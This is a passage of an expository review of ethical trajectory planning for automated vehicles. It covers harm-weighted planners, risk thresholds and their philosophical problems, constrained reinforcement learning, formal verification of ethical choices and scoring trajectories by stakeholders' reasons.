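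Geisslinger also added a risk limit to the ethical planner. With no limit, the total harm was 15.21. It fell to 14.13 with a limit of one in a thousand, 13.32 with one in ten thousand, and 12.00 with one in a hundred thousand, but rose to 12.73 with one in a million. A car that slows down to meet a strict limit can be hit from behind when other vehicles do not react, so real traffic might not show the same rise.

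The planner had not driven a real car when the dissertation was written. The prototype ran on a single processor core of a laptop and took about 2.7 milliseconds to generate and assess each trajectory. A hundred candidates would take 270 milliseconds, but the car needs a new plan every 100 milliseconds. Calculating the ethical terms takes almost none of this time, while estimating collision probabilities and harm takes much longer. Assessing many trajectories in parallel could save time.

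### Objections to the planner

According to a summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo object that the design takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. They made this criticism in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), soon after the design was published.

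The worst-off term illustrates both problems. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's prospects over their whole lives, but the planner applies it to the worst injury that might happen in the next two seconds. The worst-off term also conflicts with the other terms, as the third row of the table of imaginary choices shows.

Geisslinger treats conflicts between the principles as a reason to combine them, since each one alone can lead to choices that most people would reject, but does not answer the two critics directly. The dissertation presents the planner as a first suggestion rather than a perfect solution. Combining the principles is a reasonable answer to the point about conflict, because a weighted sum moderates the extremes, but it does not answer the point about context. If a principle has no place in traffic, the designers should remove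 it rather than give it a smaller weight. The simulations also give little reason to keep the worst-off term.

A more accurate harm model could increase harm overall. In Noah Goodall's example, the car minimises harm in a collision by hitting the motorcyclist with a helmet instead of the one without. Riders who knew this might stop wearing helmets, and injuries in ordinary crashes would then increase.

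The Munich planner avoids this result because its harm model leaves out helmets. If the speeds, masses and angles are the same, both riders have the same H, so the car may hit the rider who will suffer more. Age raises the same difficulty. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* lists a pedestrian's age among the main influences on injury, but treats it as fixed to keep the model and its ethics simple. A model without age will tend to underestimate the harm to older pedestrians, who are easier to injure. Including age would make the estimate more accurate, but the car would then be choosing between people by age.

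Leaving out helmets only partly removes the problem, because the model still includes mass. Suppose an empty 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s must hit one of two stationary cars. The impact would change the speed of a 1,000 kg car by 6.0 m/s, but that of a 2,000 kg car by only 4.3 m/s. If everything else is equal, the planner hits the heavier car, so its driver is worse off for having chosen a safer vehicle. This is easier to defend than hitting the rider who wears a helmet, because a heavy car protects its occupants partly by increasing the danger to everyone else, and a helmet does not.

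### Danger from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner estimates everyone's danger from the automated car's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and pulls in ahead of it. The car may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has measured the gap and planned its own path, but the other driver has not seen it coming and may be alarmed. Danger can also be unequal because the same collision injures one side more than the other. The planner's harm model does account for this second difference, as the example of the car and the pedestrian shows, so Tolksdorf and colleagues are only partly right that the planner ignores both. The planner does not estimate how well other people can predict the car.

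Their planner uses model predictive control and calculates two costs. The "egoistic" cost is the expected severity of a collision given the car's uncertainty about other road users. The "altruistic" cost uses the other road users' uncertainty about the car. A "collective" cost averages the two. The planner balances whichever cost is chosen against following the car's route at the desired speed.

The researchers tested the three costs in 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 involving merging and 65 from recordings of an American motorway. They ran the altruistic and collective versions with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass. In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other road users could predict it well,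 and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version increased the car's own expected harm by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced that of each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The car covered only about 1% less distance in the T-junction scenarios. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the collective version did.

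These percentages compare numbers that the planner calculates and is designed to reduce, not counts of crashes or injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues give no separate results for pedestrians or cyclists. They also did not measure the other drivers' uncertainty. Because models of how people predict an automated car are still at an early stage, they set the three levels of uncertainty by hand and gave everyone in a scenario the same level. They assumed that other people expect, on average, exactly the trajectory that the car has planned, which is not true of a driver who has not seen the car in the blind spot.

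It is also unclear how much another person's uncertainty should count as harm. Frightening a driver is less serious than injuring one. The stronger reason to avoid surprising people is that they may brake or swerve and cause a crash. The simulations could not show this effect because the other vehicles kept to their paths whatever the car did.

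## A duty not to harm when every action carries some risk

Even a car that keeps its distance and drives predictably might injure someone, since a tyre can burst or a sensor can miss a child. A duty not to harm would therefore forbid driving if it ruled out every action that might injure someone. If it ruled out only actions certain to injure someone, it would permit almost anything, even driving straight at a pedestrian, because the car might still miss. Most people's intuitions lie between these extremes. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* observes that people find it unacceptable to drive with a 1 in 10 probability of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the probability is 1 in 1 billion.

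### Forbidding all risk or only certain harm

A robot that may move only when no collision is possible will stand still in a busy corridor, because somebody could always step in front of it. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues mention it to explain why automated vehicles have to accept some remaining risk.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a similar problem for absolutism, the view that some kinds of action are wrong however much good they would do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three replies open to an absolutist. An absolute duty could forbid any action that might break it, only actions certain to break it, or actions whose chance of breaking it exceeds some threshold. Huemer rejects the first because almost every action has some chance of breaking almost any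 duty, and the second because almost nothing is certain.

Huemer also considers a duty that forbids only intended harm. Pilots who bomb a military target may not know whether they will kill civilians, but they may be sure that they don't intend to. This duty would be far too weak for a vehicle. Nobody who programs a car to drive to the station intends it to hit anyone on the way, so the duty would permit even the drive with a 1 in 10 probability of running someone over.

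A strict priority order runs into the first extreme if its top rule concerns a probability. Suppose a lexicographic planner first minimises the probability of hitting a pedestrian and then the probability of hitting another vehicle. Trajectory A has a probability of 0.0000010 of hitting a pedestrian and no chance of hitting a vehicle. For trajectory B, the probabilities are 0.0000009 and 0.2. The planner chooses B, adding a one-in-five chance of hitting a vehicle to lower the chance of hitting a pedestrian by one in ten million. Calculated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the second rule would rarely affect the choice. If the software forecasts positions with a bell curve, which never falls to zero, even a pedestrian two streets away affects the choice.

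The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this kind of ranking "implausibly fanatical". Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends it as one consistent option for absolutists, arguing that doing good may have moral worth only if the person doing it respects others. That argument does not support the ranking in the example, because both rules protect people from injury by the car.

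### A limit on the probability of harm

Huemer's third reply is a threshold, and engineers have a direct counterpart called a chance constraint:

minimise J(u) subject to P(harm) ≤ ε

P(harm) is the probability that the trajectory injures someone, and ε is the highest probability the designers allow. The maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner is a similar limit, but on expected harm.

With a bell-shaped forecast, a chance constraint becomes a minimum distance that grows with uncertainty. Suppose a car is passing a pedestrian at the kerb, and the forecast of the pedestrian's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Ignoring the width of the pedestrian's body, the side of the car must stay 0.70 metres from the forecast position to limit the probability of a collision to 0.01, 0.93 metres for 0.001, and 1.12 metres for 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in the permitted probability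 adds only about 20 centimetres to the distance.

This apparent advantage depends on an accurate forecast of rare movements, for which the software has the least data. If the true standard deviation is 0.4 metres, a gap of 0.93 metres gives a probability of about 0.01, ten times the intended limit. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* makes the general point that, because experts have been wrong before, a rational decision-maker should allow for the possibility that they are wrong again. A designer could allow for this by widening the forecast distribution, but would then have to decide by how much.

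Any particular value of ε also seems arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how an action with a 0.27 probability of breaking a promise could be not wrong at all when one with a 0.28 probability is strictly forbidden. He then tries to derive a threshold from a weak principle of rational choice, which rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

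In his example, someone is unsure whether they promised to help a friend paint her house, and would rather watch a game. Tarsney assumes that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure, and that breaking one is worse than any ordinary disappointment. If the probability of having promised is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as watching the game to reach any given level of value, so the principle rules out watching the game. A limit of 0.5 would be useless for a vehicle, and Tarsney agrees that it seems too lax for serious duties, such as a judge's duty not to punish the innocent. He treats it as the minimum caution required of anyone.

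Engineers need not reject a limit on risk because it is arbitrary, since a speed limit of 50 km/h is as arbitrary as one of 48 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits and following-distance rules already limit risk implicitly. A more serious problem is that the verdict on an action can change even if the danger stays the same.

### Splitting, repeating and spreading a risk

Jackson and Smith describe two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The skiers may be trying to kill, in which case shooting them is right, or they may be unaware of the danger, in which case an absolute duty forbids it. Suppose the limit is a 5% probability of killing an innocent person, and each skier has a 4% probability of being innocent. Each shot is permissible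 on its own, but shooting both skiers is not, because the probability that at least one is innocent is nearly 8%. The limit would therefore forbid killing both with a single bullet, even though it permits each of two separate shots.

The same problem can arise on an ordinary road. Suppose the threshold ε is 0.001, and a car has to pass two parked lorries, either of which might hide a pedestrian. A trajectory past both has a probability of harm of 0.0012, so the planner rejects it. If the planner plans only far enough ahead to pass one lorry at a time, it checks two trajectories with probabilities of 0.0006 each and accepts both. The risk to pedestrians is the same either way. A developer whose car kept failing the check could make it pass by shortening the planning horizon.

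Tarsney responds by counting choices rather than movements. If the car can stop between the lorries, it faces two choices, and each is permissible. He admits the awkward consequence that a car would have to stay behind the lorries if there were no room to stop between them, but could go ahead on an equally dangerous road with a gap.

Risks also add up over time. Suppose a car makes 10,000 manoeuvres, each with an independent 0.00001 probability of injuring someone. Each risk is a hundredth of the permitted limit, but the probability of at least one injury is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%. After a million manoeuvres, an injury is almost certain. Huemer describes the same effect in criminal courts. Judges who convicted people only when the probability of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted limit would still almost certainly punish some innocent people over millions of trials.

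Tarsney argues against absolutism by repeating a small risk. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing one innocent person to save ten others. Then it seems they may do this a thousand times, with different people each time, although someone will almost certainly die. It should make no difference if the thousand actions happen at once, or if one button triggers them all. Tarsney continues in small steps until the person knowingly kills ten named people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids. He thinks an absolutist should reject the step from many choices to one.

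That reply is harder for a developer to give than for a driver. A driver makes thousands of separate choices over the years, but a developer who releases one version of the software to a whole fleet makes a single choice that covers all of the fleet's manoeuvres, knowing that some of them will probably injure someone.

Finally, a risk limit must specify whether it applies to each person separately or to everyone together. Suppose the limit is a 0.001 probability of injury, and a manoeuvre exposes each of three people to an independent probability of 0.0008. The manoeuvre is within the limit for each person, but the probability that at least one of them is injured is about 0.0024, which exceeds the limit if it applies to the group. The Munich planner combines the risks of separate collisions only for its own vehicle, so it applies no combined limit to other road users.

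### Limits for a trip or a fleet

One remedy is to set a single risk limit for the whole trip. If the limit is 0.001, the two lorries' combined risk of 0.0012 exceeds it however the planner divides the manoeuvre.

If the limit applies to a whole trip, one person's protection depends on how much risk the car has already imposed on others. With an allowance of 0.001, a car that has used 0.0009 may impose only 0.0001 on the next cyclist, though it could have imposed the full 0.001 on the same cyclist at the start of its trip. Tarsney finds it implausible that a person's past use of a "moral risk budget" should settle whether a new risk is permissible. Huemer makes a similar objection about juries, since a jury that had already convicted somebody on weaker evidence might need stronger evidence in its next case. A passenger could also renew the allowance by ending the trip and starting another.

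Extending the limit to a fleet makes the problem worse. If each manoeuvre carries a risk of 0.00001, the fleet would reach a limit of 0.001 after 100 manoeuvres. A more practical method is to choose a tolerable rate of injury for the fleet and work out the limit for each manoeuvre in advance. If a fleet makes ten million manoeuvres a year and the regulator tolerates one injury a year, the average risk per manoeuvre may not exceed one in ten million. Every car then follows the same rule wherever it is and whatever it has done before.

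This method limits total harm but keeps little of the duty owed to each person. Like harm minimisation, it is based on total harm, but it does not require the lowest possible total. A developer could stay within the limit while placing nearly all of the danger on cyclists.

### Limits for each person

Some defenders of deontology would measure risk separately for each person who might be wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reply to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch. This approach permits both shots in the case of the skiers, because neither skier faces a risk above the limit. It also fits the idea that a driver owes the duty to each pedestrian rather than to pedestrians as a group.

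Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% probability of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random. If the limit on risk is 10% for each person, the soldier must destroy a city and kill a million people, because no resident faces more than a 10% risk. The same problem can arise on a road. One manoeuvre might impose a 0.0011 probability of injury on a single cyclist, and another a 0.0009 probability on each of 50 people at a bus stop. A limit of 0.001 per person excludes the first manoeuvre and permits the second, although the expected number of injuries is about 40 times as high for the second.

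A limit for each person therefore differs from harm minimisation, and in this example it requires much more harm. Designers could prevent the worst results by adding a second limit on the total. They would still have to address repetition, because a resident whom automated cars pass 10,000 times at a risk of 0.00001 bears the 9.5% risk alone. No single car would detect this, since each checks only its own manoeuvre.

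### Discounting the duty by its probability

Huemer prefers to give the duty a finite weight. If an action certain to break the duty has weight W against it, an action with probability p of breaking it has weight p × W against it. Two steps past the lorries, at 0.0006W each, then count the same as one step at 0.0012W, and no action becomes forbidden just because its risk crosses a threshold. Risks to several people add up in the same way.

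Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a case that seems well suited to this method, though he rejects it. A truck is carrying food to a famine, and the quickest route crosses farmland where the driver could not see any children who were playing there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running over a child counts 100 times as heavily as failing to save one person from starvation, and that taking the short cut saves half a life on average. During the harvest, when children must stay away, the probability of running over a child is 0.0001. The weighted harm is then 0.01, which is less than the benefit of 0.5, so under this method the driver should take the short cut. In the summer holidays the probability is 0.02 and the weighted harm is 2, so the driver should take the road.

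Tenenbaum agrees that a higher risk can make crossing impermissible, but he explains this by the kind of act involved rather than by multiplying a probability by a value. He holds that moral rules apply to what people intentionally do, and that risk changes what kind of act that is. Driving across a field where children play is a different act from driving across a field that is almost certainly empty. Traffic law often works this way, for instance by setting a lower speed limit near a school. But software would need a test for when one kind of act becomes the other, and that test could reintroduce a threshold in a less visible form.

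Tarsney objects that discounting gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. This is often true for a vehicle, because almost all the injuries in its planner's calculations are ones the vehicle itself would inflict. In the street with the vans, braking has an expected harm of 0.40 and swerving has 0.30. Swerving remains better when both are multiplied by W, however large W is, so the duty reduces to harm minimisation.

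The duty not to harm is preserved only if W differs between people. If harm to someone who was in no danger counts double, swerving towards the cyclist scores 0.60 and the car brakes. Any multiplier above about 1.33 gives the same result here, but a large enough difference in expected harm would still outweigh the added weight.

Another version caps the value of benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving lives has a value of at most 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of rescues can then justify a certain killing, but enough rescues can justify up to a 10% risk of killing someone. This keeps the duty absolute when the killing is certain, without ruling out every action that carries some risk. A designer could similarly cap the value of comfort and saved time well below the disvalue of an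 injury.

Lee-Stronach regards this as another consistent option for absolutists, but acknowledges that it needs an explanation of why one person's benefit should count for less because others benefit too. Repetition is also a problem. Suppose an action with a 5% risk has an expected harm of 50 and a benefit of 90, so it is permissible. A policy of doing this 25 times has an expected harm of 1,250, but its total benefit cannot exceed 100. Whether the action is permissible again depends on whether the designers assess a single manoeuvre or the whole fleet's behaviour.

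### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

British law instead requires developers to reduce a system's overall risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", as Menon and Alexander explain in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*. They must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the danger it removes. This duty applies even when the risk is already below any fixed limit. Wongpiromsarn's car kept to its lane because the risk to pedestrians was within its limit. Under British law, its developers would have to explain why moving over by a metre was not reasonably practicable.

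Several designs can meet this standard but distribute risk differently, because reducing one risk may increase another. Menon and Alexander give the example of a more sensitive object detector, which misses fewer obstacles but makes the car brake more often for objects that are not there. Their earlier paper, *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (2018), compares several ways to balance such risks, including "fairness in improvement", which reduces every risk by a similar amount, and "fairness in outcome", which brings every risk to a similar level.

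Suppose cyclists face 8 injuries per million trips and passengers face 4, and the developer can prevent 4 injuries in any combination. Fairness in improvement leaves 6 for cyclists and 2 for passengers. Fairness in outcome leaves 4 for each. The total is 8 either way, so harm minimisation does not favour either. Menon and Alexander argue that developers must explicitly justify moving risk from some people to others, even if the total falls.

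The legal standard keeps the part of non-maleficence that requires continued care, and it avoids a sharp boundary between permitted and forbidden risks. If it is applied only to total risk, however, it is close to harm minimisation with a limited allowance for cost. Like the Munich planner's risk limit, it would then not stop a car from steering at an uninvolved cyclist.

### When people may impose a risk on others

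Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, so whoever imposes a risk must justify it. Hansson considers the exposure justified only if it is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. This resembles the social contract that D'Amato and colleagues see in driving.

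This criterion differs from harm minimisation. If automated vehicles reduced total deaths but made cycling more dangerous, cyclists could object that the system did not work to their advantage. A pedestrian who never rides in a car might still benefit from deliveries, ambulances and safer crossings, but the developer would have to show that these benefits were real and that the danger was fairly shared.

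Whether a risk is to someone's advantage depends partly on whether it is judged before or after the outcome is known. People often accept a small chance of serious injury for a minor benefit, as when they cycle to a shop instead of walking to save half an hour. Before anyone is hurt, everyone may therefore have reason to accept a system that permits such risks, even though a few people will suffer terrible injuries so that many others can save time. Philosophers who base morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject disagree about which of these two standpoints matters.

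A developer has to decide before anyone knows which individuals will be hurt, but may already know which groups will face more danger. Hansson's criterion can rule out a design that puts an unfair share of that danger on cyclists. The criterion applies to the whole system, so splitting a manoeuvre in two does not change the result. For the same reason, it does not give a value of ε for a car waiting behind two parked lorries.

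## Adding rules to learned driving and checking them by logic

Engineers can write a rule or a risk limit into any of the planners described so far, even if nobody agrees on its value, but a driving policy learned from data has no place for one. The policy is the part of the software that turns a description of the surroundings into the car's next move, and here it is a neural network with parameters set by training. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GAIA-1, a model from the company Wayve with more than nine billion parameters, which learned to predict driving video from 4,700 hours of driving in London. No parameter in such a network stands for "leave cyclists enough room", so an engineer cannot look the rule up or edit it. Correcting the training data is also hard, because removing a bad example may disturb other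 learned behaviour.

Engineers can still add a rule by building it into the training, giving it to a separate program that checks each trajectory the network proposes, or writing it into an explicit goal function that the car uses whenever it makes a decision.

### Limits on average cost during training

In reinforcement learning, software drives in a simulator and receives a number called the reward after each step, for example for making progress or driving smoothly. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and a limit on it:

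maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, D(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. The training program usually enforces the limit with a multiplier, λ (the Greek letter lambda), and looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) − λ·(D(π) − d)

The multiplier rises while the average cost is above d and falls towards zero while the cost is below d. It is like the weight w on a slack variable, except that the training program finds the multiplier's value.

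Suppose a fast policy earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 1.2, a careful policy earns 90 at a cost of 0.5, and the limit is 0.6. With λ at 10, the fast policy scores 94 and the careful one 91, so training favours the fast policy. Its cost is above the limit, so λ keeps rising. When λ reaches 20, the fast policy scores 88 and the careful one 92, so training favours the careful policy.

But neither policy is the best solution to this problem. A car that drives fast on one trip in seven and carefully on the others has an average cost of exactly 0.6 and an average reward of 91.4, which is better than driving carefully every time. Unlike a ban, a limit on average cost therefore allows some dangerous driving wherever it brings the most reward, and the dangerous trips could all be past the same school.

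The total cost also usually discounts later steps. If each tenth of a second counts 1% less than the one before, an injury ten seconds into a drive counts only 37% as much as one at the start. Discounting is convenient for training a network, but it has no moral justification.

### An agent trained to limit harm

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used this method to train a driving agent called EthicAR. A network with a memory of recent events chooses a target speed, a target lateral position and a planning time of up to two seconds. Conventional software then plans a smooth path and steers the vehicle along it. The network receives the positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, with no sensor errors simulated.

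The cost uses the Munich planner's harm formula and gives equal weight to three of the planner's four terms (total harm, equality and the worst-off), leaving out responsibility. A "selfish" version of the agent counts only the danger to its own vehicle.

Li and Okhrin estimate collision probabilities differently from the Munich researchers. Their software first checks whether the car's outline would overlap another road user's at the forecast position, and sets the probability to zero if it would not. Passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare therefore adds nothing to the cost, although a small wobble could kill the cyclist.

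The reward also contains moral choices. It subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road, so only the cost distinguishes hitting a person from leaving the road.

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the cost is close to zero at most steps and the network has little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore made the training program replay moments more often if the network had badly mispredicted their reward or cost. They trained each agent for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo recordings in six American cities, and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risk in the tests for a cost limit of 0.6. All the agents count harm to everyone unless marked otherwise.

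| Agent | Risk to own vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No harm cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Harm as a penalty in the reward, no limit | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Limit, but no memory | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Limit, but no extra replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| EthicAR | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| EthicAR, selfish version | 0.041 | 0.099 |

EthicAR reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the agent that had no harm cost. Adding harm to the reward as an ordinary penalty reduced it by 60%, and the two agents that had a limit but lacked one of EthicAR's other features did no better. The limit alone therefore does not explain EthicAR's advantage. EthicAR's lead over the selfish version is uncertain because the results vary a lot: its risk to others was 0.071, with a spread of 0.074. With a limit of 1.0, the selfish version had the lower risk to its own vehicle, 0.025 against 0.031.

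In one test scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. EthicAR stayed behind, while the agent without a harm cost and two of the other agents tried to squeeze past. In another, a car turned right into the agent's path. EthicAR gave way although it had priority, and two of the other agents crashed. These cases suggest that the training made EthicAR drive more carefully in general. But the main comparison uses the same risk formula that EthicAR learned to reduce, and Li and Okhrin do not give a crash rate for the 75 scenarios.

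Training does not guarantee that a policy will meet even the average limit. With the limit at 1.0, only EthicAR met it consistently by the end of training, although two other agents trained under the same constraint. The average could also differ on unfamiliar roads. In the street with the vans, the cost terms favour swerving towards the cyclist, as they do in the Munich planner without its responsibility term. Only testing can show whether the trained network would swerve.

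### Checking each proposed trajectory

A separate checker can apply a rule every time. The Munich fail-safe check evaluates only the proposed trajectory, not how the planner produced it, so it could supervise a learned planner as *SanDRA* does a large language model.

The checker needs a description of the surroundings. A network that goes straight from camera images to steering may not produce a list of objects, so engineers have to run separate perception software alongside it, and the rule cannot protect a pedestrian whom that software misses. The checker also needs an acceptable alternative when it rejects a proposal, but in an unavoidable collision every trajectory breaks a rule, so it has to choose the least bad one.

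### Proving that software picks the least bad option

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, showed how to prove that a program makes this choice as its designers intended. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, they had built such a program for an unmanned aircraft. The decisions come from a "rational agent", a program that represents its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, so engineers can inspect the reasons for each choice.

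In the system described in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), engineers use testing or verification to ensure that normal behaviour is acceptable, and ethical reasoning begins only in exceptional circumstances. A planner then proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. The agent's policy ranks the principles for that context. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), this policy is a total order, meaning that it ranks every principle relative to every other. If every plan violates a principle, the agent picks the least unethical one.

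Dennis and colleagues verified the agent by model checking, in which a program checks every state the software can reach for violations of a stated property. They proved that the agent violates a principle only when all the other available plans are worse. The proof covers every case in the model, which makes it much stronger evidence than a set of test drives. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies similar verification to a "consequence engine", a component that evaluates a robot's possible actions.

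The proof covers the agent's choices only "to the best of its beliefs", so it does not rule out harm caused by sensor errors. Suppose the policy ranks "do not steer at someone who is in no danger" above "do not hit a person". In the street with the vans, braking violates the lower principle and swerving violates both, so the agent brakes. If the sensors miss the cyclist, however, the planner labels the swerve as violating nothing, and the agent swerves into the cyclist even though the proof is still correct. The proof also takes the ranking as given, so an agent that ranked avoiding damage to its paintwork above avoiding harm to a pedestrian could pass the same test.

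### Deriving obligations from utilities

Dennis and colleagues begin with a ranking written by people, whereas Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas, in *Algorithmic Ethics*, work out which obligations follow from the values that a controller assigns to outcomes. This could help with software that maximises a reward, since its designers may not know which obligations the reward implies for the car.

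They use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The logic that engineers normally use for verification deals with what must happen, and in that logic anything that must happen does happen. A car that ought to give way may fail to do so, and it may then have further duties, so obligation needs rules of its own. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adopt a version by the philosopher John Horty called dominance act utilitarianism. It derives obligations in three steps:

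1. List the options open to the car and give a value to every future that could follow from each.
2. Discard an option if another is at least as good whatever other road users do, and better in some cases.
3. Look at the options that remain. The car ought to ensure something if every one of them guarantees it.

Suppose a car is behind a cyclist and can either stay there or pass closely. The cyclist may ride straight on or swerve around a pothole, and the designers have given the outcomes these values:

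| Option | Cyclist rides straight | Cyclist swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 8 | 7 |
| Pass closely | 5 | 0 |

Staying behind is better in both cases, so it is the only option left, and the car ought to stay behind. Now suppose the designers care more about speed and raise the value of a successful close pass from 5 to 10. Passing is then better if the cyclist rides straight, but staying behind is still better if the cyclist swerves. Neither option eliminates the other, so the car is no longer obliged to stay behind.

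It would not come back if the designers changed the value of hitting the cyclist from 0 to minus one million. The logic leaves out how likely each case is and how much the values differ, so a small gain in the good case is enough to keep a deadly option permissible. This is a serious weakness for a vehicle, because nearly every dangerous manoeuvre saves time when nothing goes wrong.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a program that checks whether a controller has a given obligation, not whether it fulfils that obligation. They tried it on a simplified model of a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. Except in the state where it had given up trying to join, the controller had no obligation to avoid every future collision, because another car might always hit it. This agrees with the earlier finding that no vehicle in traffic can keep the strictest rule against collisions.

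They then added a second car that normally avoids collisions, and gave a high value to yielding. The controller now had an obligation not to collide at the next step while merging. When they changed the values so that refusing to yield was also optimal, the obligation disappeared and the controller gained permission to drive aggressively. In another version, a preference for considerate cruising removed an ambulance's permission to leave the motorway early. A designer looking only at the values could easily miss effects like these.

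Applying the logic to RSS exposed problems in its wording. Under the rule "Right of way is given, not taken", traffic would stop if nobody were given right of way, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a duty on the group to let someone go. Their first attempt at the rest of the rule was also faulty, because it implied that a car sliding out of control into a junction ought to make everyone else give way.

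A more important problem is that RSS makes a car responsible only for possible accidents between itself and others. A car that brakes repeatedly for no reason may cause the car behind to do the same, and a third car may then run into the second. In Horty's logic, a car that could refrain from helping to bring about an accident, and deliberately does not, counts as bringing it about. RSS therefore lets a car help bring about accidents between others. Gerdes and Thornton had noticed a similar gap in their own rules. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left the RSS rule about avoidable accidents out of their analysis because they considered it too vague to formalise. A clearer version might close part of the gap.

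The controller in these tests has only a handful of states, such as merging and cruising. A neural network has no predefined list of states, so someone would have to build a simplified model of its behaviour, and the result of the check would apply to the car only if that model was accurate. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) and *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) have since extended the approach to learned policies.

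### An explicit goal function

Gros and colleagues would keep neural networks for recognising objects and predicting movement, and leave decisions to a symbolic layer, which is software that reasons with explicit facts and rules. This layer contains a goal function that scores the car's options. They call the combination "hybrid AI". It allows developers to be responsible for how well the car drives and regulators for the goals it is given.

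EthicAR also has an explicit formula for harm, but uses it only during training. Afterwards the car runs only the network, so a regulator who wanted cyclists to count for more would have to ask for it to be retrained. In Gros and colleagues' design, the car evaluates the goal function at every decision, so an engineer can change a weight directly and see which options it affects. The drawback is that people have to write the knowledge down by hand, which Gros and colleagues acknowledge is expensive and prone to error. They also acknowledge that the possible chains of reasoning multiply quickly as facts are added.

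They propose basing the goal function on Augmented Utilitarianism, a framework by Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester that aims to minimise harm. Its broad definition of harm takes into account the outcome of an act, the act itself, the person who performs it and how it appears to whoever experiences it. A close pass that injures nobody could therefore still count as harmful if it frightened a cyclist.

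The initial list of attributes includes physical damage, psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle. Members of the public would rank these for high-risk and low-risk situations and suggest others. Regulators would then check the result against the law, and the process would repeat as opinions changed.

Gros and colleagues do not give a formula or report a driving test. A duty not to harm could enter a score as a penalty for steering at someone who was in no danger, which would work much like the extra weight on harm to uninvolved people considered earlier. A large enough difference in expected harm would still outweigh the penalty, so the duty would no longer be a deontic constraint. Designers who want a constraint would have to apply it before the scoring begins.

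### Scoring trajectories by people's reasons

An explicit score can also judge trajectories from any planner, including a learned one. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, base theirs on "meaningful human control", the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it affects. The score for a trajectory T is

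S(T) = B · Σ wᵢ · Sᵢ(T)

Sᵢ(T) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the trajectory satisfies person i on average over its duration, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The balance factor B is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero.

They tested the score in a simulation based on a real incident, in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. The simulated cyclist rides at 5 km/h on an otherwise empty two-lane road with a 30 km/h limit. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants room and no car close behind for long. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind the cyclist.

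With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight on the cyclist favoured the large-gap overtake, and more weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could switch the result.

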